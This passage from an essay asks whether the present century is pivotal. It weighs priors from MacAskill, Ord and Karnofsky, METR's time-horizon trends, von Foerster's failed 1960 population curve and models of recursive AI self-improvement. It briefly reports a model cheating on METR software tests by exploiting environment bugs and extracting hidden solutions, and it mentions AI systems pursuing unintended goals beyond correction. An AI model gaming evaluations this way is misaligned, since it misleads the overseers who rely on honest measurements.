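The correction is right, but it supports the pivotality claim less than an increase of thirteen orders of magnitude suggests. Nearly all the added probability comes from futures in which humanity dies out, where the most influential million are among billions of people rather than a trillion trillion. The 10% chance of extinction is also a judgement about how dangerous the present is, which is much of what people disagree about. With a one-in-a-million chance, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 1 in 7.7 billion. Still, Mogensen showed that an astronomically low prior requires being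 almost certain that humanity will survive.

Mogensen also found MacAskill's definition of influence unclear, because it depends on separating direct spending from investment. MacAskill counted time spent recruiting more impartial altruists as investment, yet he allowed that somebody in 1600 might have had influence by shaping the values of the age, which sounds much like recruitment. Mogensen could find no principle that separated the two. The natural one, that investing means using resources for the sake of the distant future, would make almost everything done for the long run an investment. This objection matters most to donors deciding when to spend, and less to whether an age is decisive, since an age could settle humanity's future even if donors could do little about it.

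### Ord's alternative prior

In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Toby Ord agreed with MacAskill that the evidence probably couldn't overcome a prior as low as MacAskill's, but he was quite sure the prior was wrong. MacAskill had picked an end point for civilisation and given every century before it an equal chance of being the most influential. Ord thought the chance should fall over time, because an early extinction or permanent lock-in prevents any later one.

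Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events of unknown frequency. If something could have happened in each of n periods and never did, the chance of it happening in the next is 1/(n + 2). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a first pivotal event in the coming century is about 1 in 2,000. A variant that Ord preferred gives about 1 in 4,000. But he also thought that periods should be measured in human lives rather than years, because so many people have lived recently. He estimated that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. That raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% with his preferred variant, and quite ordinary evidence could raise it above 10%.

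MacAskill was suspicious of Ord's rule. He pointed out that it would have the first person who ever lived assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. The result also depends on when the counting starts, which could be the origin of mammals or the start of the information age. And the probabilities don't add up to 100%. If only three people will ever live, one of them must be the most influential, but the rule gives them a combined chance of 75%.

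Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for qualities like strength when the total population is known. He meant it for cases where one event rules out later ones, or where nobody knows how many people there will be. He also thought MacAskill's prior was implausible because it implied, before anyone had looked at the evidence, that extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century was almost impossible.

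Someone then asked Ord how probable his prior made it that the most influential century was already past, and he replied, "Quite high". The simplest version of the rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without a pivotal event. Ord admitted that this counted against the prior, though he didn't think it quite ruled it out. He had also argued that anyone unsure which prior to use should mix the two, and that even a modest share for his would give a substantial result. When a commenter pointed out that 2,000 uneventful centuries were evidence against his prior, he agreed that this might reduce or even eliminate the effect of mixing.

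Ord made a good case that the prior should fall over time, but not that it is as high as 5%. Even a 5% prior would be the chance of a pivotal event from any cause.

### Karnofsky on an unusual century

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky relied less on the choice of formula than on what anyone can see about the present. He considered a sceptic who says humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human, and expects the future to be as long as the past. The sceptic would therefore give any one century a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance would be below 1 in 10 million.

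Karnofsky replied that the centuries are not alike. Civilisation is about 10,000 years old, and people have already built computers and begun to explore the solar system. He therefore thought it reasonable to expect a stable galaxy-wide civilisation to begin within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give a 10% chance that it begins within the next 100. Either way, a given century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most for its launch. He conceded that this was still about 100 times too low to support his own estimate of 15% to 30%.

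Karnofsky offered further signs that this century is special. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and it can't keep growing at the present rate for more than about 80 centuries. AI research is also very young. He cited a report by Open Philanthropy that extended the reasoning behind Laplace's rule to AI. Its only inputs were how long people had been trying to build human-level AI, how much they had invested, and that they hadn't succeeded. As of 2021, its best guess was a 20% chance of success by 2100. A few decades of failure are weak evidence that success is far off. But the report estimated only when human-level AI would arrive, not whether its arrival would be decisive.

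MacAskill accepted that the present is unusual and regarded fast growth as the strongest argument against his view. If the world economy grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. So the period of fast growth must be short, and a critical invention is more likely to come while people are inventing things quickly. He thought that anyone who sees a 10% chance that the hinge of history falls in a period of fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls within the present 10,000 years or so. But he objected that this doesn't single out the present century. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, 10% comes to 1 in 1,000 for each, the same figure Karnofsky reached before considering the evidence about AI.

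Karnofsky also distrusted any rule that dismisses people merely for saying their cause is hugely important. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and such a rule would reliably lead them to conclude that they don't. This is a good reason not to treat a low probability as zero, but it doesn't show that the probability should be higher. Because the rule could be right in nearly every century and still fail in the one where it matters most, the evidence is worth examining even when the prior is low. MacAskill partly agreed. In 2019 he thought it plausible that a credence of 0.1% would still justify spending significant resources as if the claim were true.

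### Would a false claim have had this feature too?

We can also apply Laplace's rule to the prophecies themselves. If 998 independent claims that an age was decisive had failed and none had come true, the rule would give the next one a 1 in 1,000 chance. To reach 1 in 100 million, a historian would need about 100 million failures. The record of failure can therefore justify strong scepticism, but not the extremely low figures, which come from counting future people. A historian who uses the failures to set the prior also can't count them again as proof that believers reason badly.

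How far a special feature of the AI claim should raise its probability depends on the feature's Bayes factor, which is the share of true claims that have the feature divided by the share of false claims that have it. The first share is hard to estimate because there are so few agreed true claims. But it can't be more than 100%, so we can calculate the maximum Bayes factor from the false claims alone. If 5% of false claims had the feature, the Bayes factor would be at most 20. The most useful question about each difference between the AI claim and failed prophecies is therefore whether a false claim would have had that feature too. Historians can at least look for the answer, since false claims are plentiful.

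The figures in this example are invented. Out of a million claims that an age is decisive, 1,000 are true, so the prior is 1 in 1,000. Some feature, such as a measured trend, occurs in 90% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones, which makes 900 true claims with the feature and 49,950 false ones. The Bayes factor is 18, and the feature raises a claim's probability from 0.1% to about 1.8%, so the claim is still very probably false.

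Now suppose there are three such features and they are independent, meaning that among both the true claims and the false ones, having one feature doesn't change a claim's chance of having the others. Then 729 of the true claims have all three, but only about 125 of the false ones do. The Bayes factor is 18 × 18 × 18, or 5,832, and the probability rises to about 85%.

The prior still makes an enormous difference. The table applies the same invented features to three of the priors, though each is for a slightly different claim.

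| Prior | With one feature | With three independent features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million (MacAskill, smaller future) | about 1 in 5.6 million | about 1 in 17,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (Karnofsky, before the evidence about AI) | 1.8% | 85% |
| 5% (Ord, counting lives) | 49% | 99.7% |

If we start from the lowest prior, no comparison with past prophecies could make the claim likely. Raising its probability to even 1 in 10 would take a feature, or a set of features, found in fewer than 1 in 10 million false claims, and nobody has records of that many claims. A few features that are rare among false claims could be enough if the prior is 1 in 1,000.

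But the three features would have to be independent. If they always occur together, finding one means finding all three, and the probability stays at 1.8%. Real cases usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose that half of the false claims with the first feature also have the second, and half of those have the third, while true claims have each at the same 90% rate as before. The second and third features then contribute a factor of only 1.8 each, and the probability is about 5.5%. This kind of overlap is a real possibility with AI. Experts may believe the claim because they have seen the trends, in which case treating their endorsement as separate evidence partly counts the trends twice. A claim based on computer engineering was also never likely to appeal to revelation, so the lack of such an appeal adds little evidence.

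## Do measured trends in computing power and capability set the AI case apart?

MacAskill complained in 2020 that the arguments for a decisive present generally did not extrapolate trends. AI researchers now have plenty of trends to extrapolate. They estimate how much computing goes into each model, test every new model on long lists of tasks, and plot the scores against release dates, updating the plots every few months. Preachers who announced the Second Coming had nothing comparable, but some secular forecasters did, and the date given in one of their best-known forecasts has just arrived. In 1960, three members of an electrical engineering department in Illinois fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

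### Compute and the Epoch index

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fourfold a year, it grows about a millionfold in ten years. The Indian Express reported in April 2026 (*How do you measure an AI boom?*) that companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of sustaining progress. But compute is an input, so its growth measures effort rather than gains in capability.

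Epoch measures results with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one number. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 125.8. The company's later models reached 142.3 (o1, December 2024), 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. Scores rose at about that pace from GPT-5 to Astra.

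It is harder to say how much improvement one point on the index represents. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims of exponential progress or of hitting a wall need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. He thinks no such scale exists for AI. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but a small gain in score may reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. If he is right, the index is good evidence that models are improving but much weaker evidence that they are improving 90% faster.

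### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, proposed measuring AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a task takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

METR first timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks that took them between one second and 16 hours. It then ran each model about eight times on every task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as:

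P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. If b is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model should succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. So a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model works for 12 hours, or that it can do whatever a person can do in that time.

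The horizon has grown from seconds to hours, according to figures the journalist Timothy B. Lee lists in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). It was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR then put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

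METR published its newest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays an account from The Information, a technology news site, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on the starting date. The 2025 paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a longer set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series and 89 days for models since 2024. Two months later, METR reported that a change in its modelling assumptions would lower recent values by up to 20%. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110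 days, for the November update.

The gap between these figures matters a great deal to anyone who extrapolates. The table starts from a horizon of one working week.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | under 4 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 10 weeks | about 2 years |
| 89 days | 17 times | 17 weeks | more than 5 years |

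After one year, the task length forecast by doubling every 89 days is nearly five times that forecast by doubling every 196 days. After two years, it is about 22 times as long. Both rates come from METR's analysis of the same models.

The latest values are also the least certain. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the model's limit, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so its 12-hour horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Only five of the 228 tasks in the later set took 16 hours or more. Cheating is another difficulty. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs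 in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Its horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR considered none of these values reliable.

The November update adds tasks that should take people far longer, which ought to help, but long tasks are expensive to check against people. If two specialists each did fifty 32-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work.

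The measured trend also depends on which models are included. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone can appear to show one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate. The acceleration becomes clear when unreleased models are included, but outsiders can't test those. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

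### Tests and real work

Most of the criticism of METR's chart concerns what the tasks leave out. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score every task, that none involves dealing with other agents, and that mistakes have consequences in only a few. METR had already listed these limits. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers, which is more damaging because those times are the chart's unit of measurement. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, thinks that 50% success is a low bar, and that a high score on software tasks doesn't show that a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly.

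METR has tested how far the results carry over. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found they differed more than a hundredfold between benchmarks. The November report includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

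AI companies have begun to publish internal figures, which avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. By October they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

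In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used company data to estimate the longest tasks that AI agents complete 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for badly specified tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that the task length measured at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

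Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to assume that an AI with a one-week horizon can replace a researcher for a week. It is weaker evidence that progress is slow, since agents at OpenAI doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months. Part of the gap also arises because METR measures horizons by timing capable people who are new to a task, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

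Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, a gain of 15 points a year means the horizon doubles every four months, which is close to METR's recent figures. But this agreement is not independent support, because the rule came from comparing the two measures, and both rely on tasks that somebody can score.

### The population curve that ended this month

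Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) suggested in *Doomsday* that a larger human population might grow faster per head, because people can communicate and cooperate against nature. Animal populations usually grow more slowly as they get larger. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food as the bottle fills. In the paper's model, the growth rate per person rises with the population, N. With the fitted values, the yearly increase is roughly proportional to N².

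This produces hyperbolic growth, which is faster than exponential. An exponential curve doubles at fixed intervals. On their curve, each doubling takes about half of the time left before a certain date, so infinitely many doublings fit in before it:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

In this formula t is the year. The paper fitted it to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, with a typical deviation of only about 7%, and gave the final date a margin of 5.5 years either way. Predictions based on later data seemed to be getting closer to the true date. The paper calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his day, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

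The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates of the real population.

| Year | Formula | Real population | Yearly growth on the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |

For over thirty years, the real population stayed close to the curve and mostly a little above it. The historian Alan MacEachern notes that the formula did better than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the population began to fall behind it around 1993 (as reported in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*). The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead of the formula in 1994. Their dates differ by about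 a year because the population was crossing the curve at the time. On 13 November 2026, about 8.3 billion people were alive, and the United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*.

The curve failed because the conditions behind it changed. For most of history, a larger population produced more food and better techniques, which let it grow further. From the 1960s, parents in much of the world had fewer children even though they could feed more, a choice the formula did not account for. The global fertility rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. By 2020 the formula implied growth of 14% a year, equivalent to one birth for every seven people alive and no deaths.

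The trend broke long before the forecast visibly failed. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates the peak of the population growth rate to the early 1960s, within a few years of the paper. But the population was then growing faster than the formula required and had built up a lead, so the error stayed hidden for another three decades, and a check in 1985 would have shown the forecast holding up well.

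Run backwards, the paper's formula also puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, well before the universe existed. The paper acknowledges this and attributes it to the assumption that people could communicate, which could not hold that far back. Because the formula fails so badly for the distant past, it is risky to rely on it for the future.

It is unclear how seriously von Foerster meant the date. It was his 115th birthday, as Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out, and he wanted governments to hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. The economist Javier Birchenall, whom the newspaper quotes, sees nothing wrong with the mathematics but thinks the mistake was to treat a temporary stage of demographic history as a permanent law.

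People in 1960 already thought that equations set von Foerster's forecast apart from a prophecy. Time magazine introduced him as the latest man to warn of extinction, and said he did so "not as a mystic does" after a shattering revelation, but with scholarly equations. That contrast was accurate, but his forecast still failed. Defenders of the AI claim now draw much the same contrast between their forecasts and prophecy.

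### Shrinking phases and exploding output

The historian Henry Adams had tried something similar half a century earlier, with far less data. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), he divided the history of thought into phases and supposed that each phase's length in years was the square root of the previous one's. He gave the mechanical phase, which began around 1600 with Galileo, 300 years, which implied that the religious phase before it had lasted 90,000. An electrical phase of about 17 years would follow, then an "ethereal" phase of about four, and thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams knew that the starting figures were uncertain, and he calculated that if the mechanical phase lasted another hundred years, the end would come around 2025.

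Adams had noticed a real acceleration. In his autobiography he supported it with figures for world coal output, which he said had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. But he chose the boundaries between his phases himself and borrowed the idea of a phase from chemistry. Nobody could have measured when the mechanical phase ended, so hardly any observation could have corrected him before 1921. The AI trends are much easier to correct, because METR's critics can name the tasks they think are unrealistic and METR can add others.

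The economist David Roodman took more care with a similar idea in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy. He fitted a model to estimates of world economic output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the model, output feeds back into what produces it, including technology, and random shocks disrupt growth. Output usually explodes in the fitted model, with a median date of 2047.

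Roodman took the model's impossible prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model left something out, such as the limits of natural resources. When he allowed for those limits, collapse became possible too. His figures for ancient output are partly guesswork, and growth in recent decades has been slower than the model predicts. He concluded that the world economy may be less stable in the long run than a century or two of steady growth suggests. The failure of von Foerster's curve doesn't refute this modest conclusion.

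Alexander's *1960* (2019) connects these models to AI. He suggests that slower population growth cancelled von Foerster's explosion, because new ideas come from people, and that AI could restart it by turning money into researchers. This would be a new cause of growth, and curves fitted to past population or output can't show whether it will work.

### A trend is not a law

Three years before von Foerster's paper, the philosopher Karl Popper used population growth to illustrate the same mistake. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he distinguished laws from trends. A law holds everywhere and rules something out, as the conservation of energy rules out a perpetual motion machine, whereas a trend describes what happened at a certain time and place and rules out nothing about next year. Popper observed that population growth, which had persisted for hundreds or even thousands of years, could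 change within a decade, as it did in the decade after he wrote.

Popper argued in *Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences*, a 1948 lecture, that scientific predictions are normally conditional. For example, water in a kettle will boil if it is heated enough under ordinary pressure. A prophecy is an unconditional claim that something will happen. Astronomers can safely make such claims about eclipses because the solar system is nearly isolated from outside disturbance and its motions repeat. Popper thought that societies have neither property, so the success of astronomy doesn't justify historical prophecies.

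By this standard the 1960 paper was sounder than its reputation. According to its subtitle, the population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" in the last two millennia. The predicted date depended on that condition. Population did not keep growing that way, so the date no longer follows, but the conditional statement has not been refuted. AI forecasts have the same structure. "If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about two years of human work by late 2028" is simple arithmetic. Without the condition it is a prophecy, and the chart does not show that the doubling will continue.

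Some trends have been excellent guides to the future, and Popper allowed for this. He accepted that trends can have explanations, and held that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that explain it. For example, Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, saw in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue. He later lengthened the interval, but the trend held for more than fifty years. It held because companies kept finding it worth the money to make smaller components, and many of them planned their work around it.

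For AI those conditions include money, chips, electricity, data and new ideas. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident. Outsiders can't easily check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

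### How much the trends add

The faster doubling time that METR tentatively noticed in 2025, about four months, has so far predicted the horizons of later models well. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. By the time GPT-6 Astra appeared seventeen months later, doubling every seven months would have raised that to about 10 hours, and doubling every four months to about 35. The reported figure is about a working week, or 40 hours, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed in between. Adams had no evidence this good, but von Foerster's formula also predicted well for three decades, and it fit its data more closely and drew on a far longer series.

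These results justify taking the next year or two of the trend seriously. They are much weaker evidence about the point where a forecast becomes dramatic, because the curve usually has to continue there under conditions nobody has yet observed. Von Foerster's formula, for example, was useful for planning food supplies in 1980 but failed to describe 2020.

Even if the trend continued, most of the pivotality claim would remain unproved, because neither the charts nor the compute figures measure whether people could lose control of AI or whether a later generation could undo what this one had done. A model with a ten-year horizon might make loss of control or irreversible change possible, but the chart would look the same if the model only made software cheap.

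How much a measured trend should raise the probability of the claim depends on which failed prophecies the claim is compared with. Measured trends are probably rare among failed prophecies as a whole, since so many of those are religious, so a trend can have a large Bayes factor in that comparison. But Landau-Taylor's technological scares often extended real trends. Nobody has counted how many did, but if we assume half for illustration, the factor is at most 2, which would raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 500. Technological scares are still the fairer comparison, because anyone who reads METR's charts is already choosing between secular forecasts, many of which also came with charts.

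## Does having a causal mechanism set the AI case apart?

Von Foerster fitted a curve to past populations, and it failed when parents began to have fewer children. A forecaster who knows the mechanism behind a trend can watch that as well as the curve. Defenders of the AI claim describe two mechanisms. In the first, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. In the second, capable systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend, and people can no longer correct them. But Thomas Malthus, Karl Marx and the population alarmists of the 1960s also explained how their predictions would come about, so a mechanism alone does not separate the AI claim from the failed ones.

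### From Good's argument to a threshold

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the first mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and he thought it more probable than not that all this would happen in the twentieth century.

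The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because an explosion also requires that the gains not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, that machine designs another that is 5% better, and each later gain is half the previous one. Every machine improves on its predecessor, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

A simple equation makes the requirement exact. It is the starting point of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought:

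rate of improvement = k × A^r

Here A is AI capability, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly a gain in capability speeds up further gains. The table assumes that the first doubling of A takes one year.

| r | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer than the one before | 75 years |
| 1 | the same time as the one before | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 29% less time than the one before | 3.3 years |

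In a simple model of AI improving itself, its capability, A, grows at a rate proportional to A^r and first doubles after one year. Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as capable. If r is 0.5, AI keeps improving itself, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity in the model after about 3.4 years.

Suppose AI can already do research as well as a person. Doubling its efficiency, A, then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. They usually make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work and each discovery leaves harder ones to find. Economists calculate r as 1 + λ − β, where λ measures the return to extra researchers and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β. For example, suppose doubling the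 number of researchers raises their output by 60%. Progress then speeds up if each doubling of efficiency makes the next one 40% harder, but slows down if it makes the next one 80% harder.

Hardly anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable. Like Roodman's report on economic growth, the Forethought essay treats the infinity as a sign that the equation leaves something out. One candidate is the time each round of the loop takes. If building and testing a new AI always takes at least a month, infinitely many rounds cannot fit into 3.4 years, however large each gain is. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. The essay also notes that a model of efficiency describes an explosion of AI labour, not quite the explosion of intelligence Good had in mind.

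### What the companies report

AI now does much of the routine work in AI research. The DeepLearning.AI article *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company introduced its coding tool. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. He guessed that spending rose fastest when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

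These figures measure how much AI the companies use, which is easier to count than how much it discovers. METR tried to measure discovery using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated very roughly that each further 1% gain took about 16 hours of skilled work, or $2,500, much of it spent on ideas that failed. It then let six AI models continue from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for about a 4% gain at that rate. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.

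Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that does research to a robot that helps to pick apples. Several prominent researchers have observed that AI contributes to frontier research on its own but solves only the easier problems, the low-hanging fruit. If so, an early burst of AI discoveries could be a poor guide to later progress.

METR found that Anthropic's internal capability scores have risen faster since October 2025. This is the most direct evidence that research has sped up, but the range of the estimate is too wide to establish that the pace has doubled. More chips and staff would also raise the scores, so even a lasting doubling wouldn't show that AI was driving its own progress.

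### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

The most careful attempt to find out is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human staff or chips. In their model this happens when three quantities multiply to more than one:

1. the return to research, meaning how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows;
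2. the response of research effort to better AI;
3. the response of AI capability to better algorithms.

They estimated the first at 1, because algorithms and research inputs had both been tripling every year. They estimated the third at 6.5, measuring capability on Epoch's index, the ECI. The second therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher would have to make a company's research about 15% more productive.

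Hardly any direct evidence on this number exists, so the estimate comes from a survey of Anthropic's technical staff. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies disagreed about whether AI helped programmers at all. The staff later said that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, well short of the 15% threshold. Reaching that threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

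Cunningham and colleagues think that four times is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a separate METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would come to between 2% and 4% a point. But the threshold could also be lower than they assumed. They took the growth of algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of a tenfold improvement each year. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% from Anthropic's survey. However, inputs have probably grown faster too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

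So the loop is probably not self-sustaining now, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty, and research seems to be responding more strongly to better AI. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists called their calibration "very loose". They considered several bottlenecks that might make an acceleration fade, did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also finds the evidence suggestive but highly uncertain, and argues for experiments over more modelling of old data.

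The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient, a task where a computer can check the result, without becoming much better at running a company or discovering drugs. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would satisfy the equation but do much less than broad acceleration to make this age decisive.

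### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects to the much stronger claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by Bostrom, the intelligence of AI doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad considers predictions of such growth extraordinary claims that need extraordinary evidence.

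Thorstad's most substantial reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put in far more money and labour, while the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem because it comes from the subject rather than the people who study it.

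The equation already accounts for falling research productivity through β. The chip industry shows that a field can sustain rapid progress while its research productivity collapses, provided the number of researchers grows fast enough. Self-improving AI would supply the extra researchers itself. Whether it would supply enough depends on the size of two numbers, and falling productivity in other industries cannot settle that question.

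Thorstad's second argument is that bottlenecks limit growth. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and physical limits may eventually stop further improvement. This is a good argument against growth by many orders of magnitude, but a tenfold acceleration would still be enormous.

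He also points out that computers have needed exponential increases in computing power to make linear gains at chess, weather forecasting and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this difficulty by not measuring intelligence. They ask how much more research a company gets done with a model that scores a point higher, which a company could in principle measure.

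The philosopher David Chalmers had supported the idea of an intelligence explosion by comparing Turing with an average person. He argued that a small difference in their ability to design machines meant that Turing could invent the computer while the average person would invent nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries hadn't yet been made. He is right, and Chalmers's mistake resembles von Foerster's, since a high return at one time doesn't show that returns will stay high.

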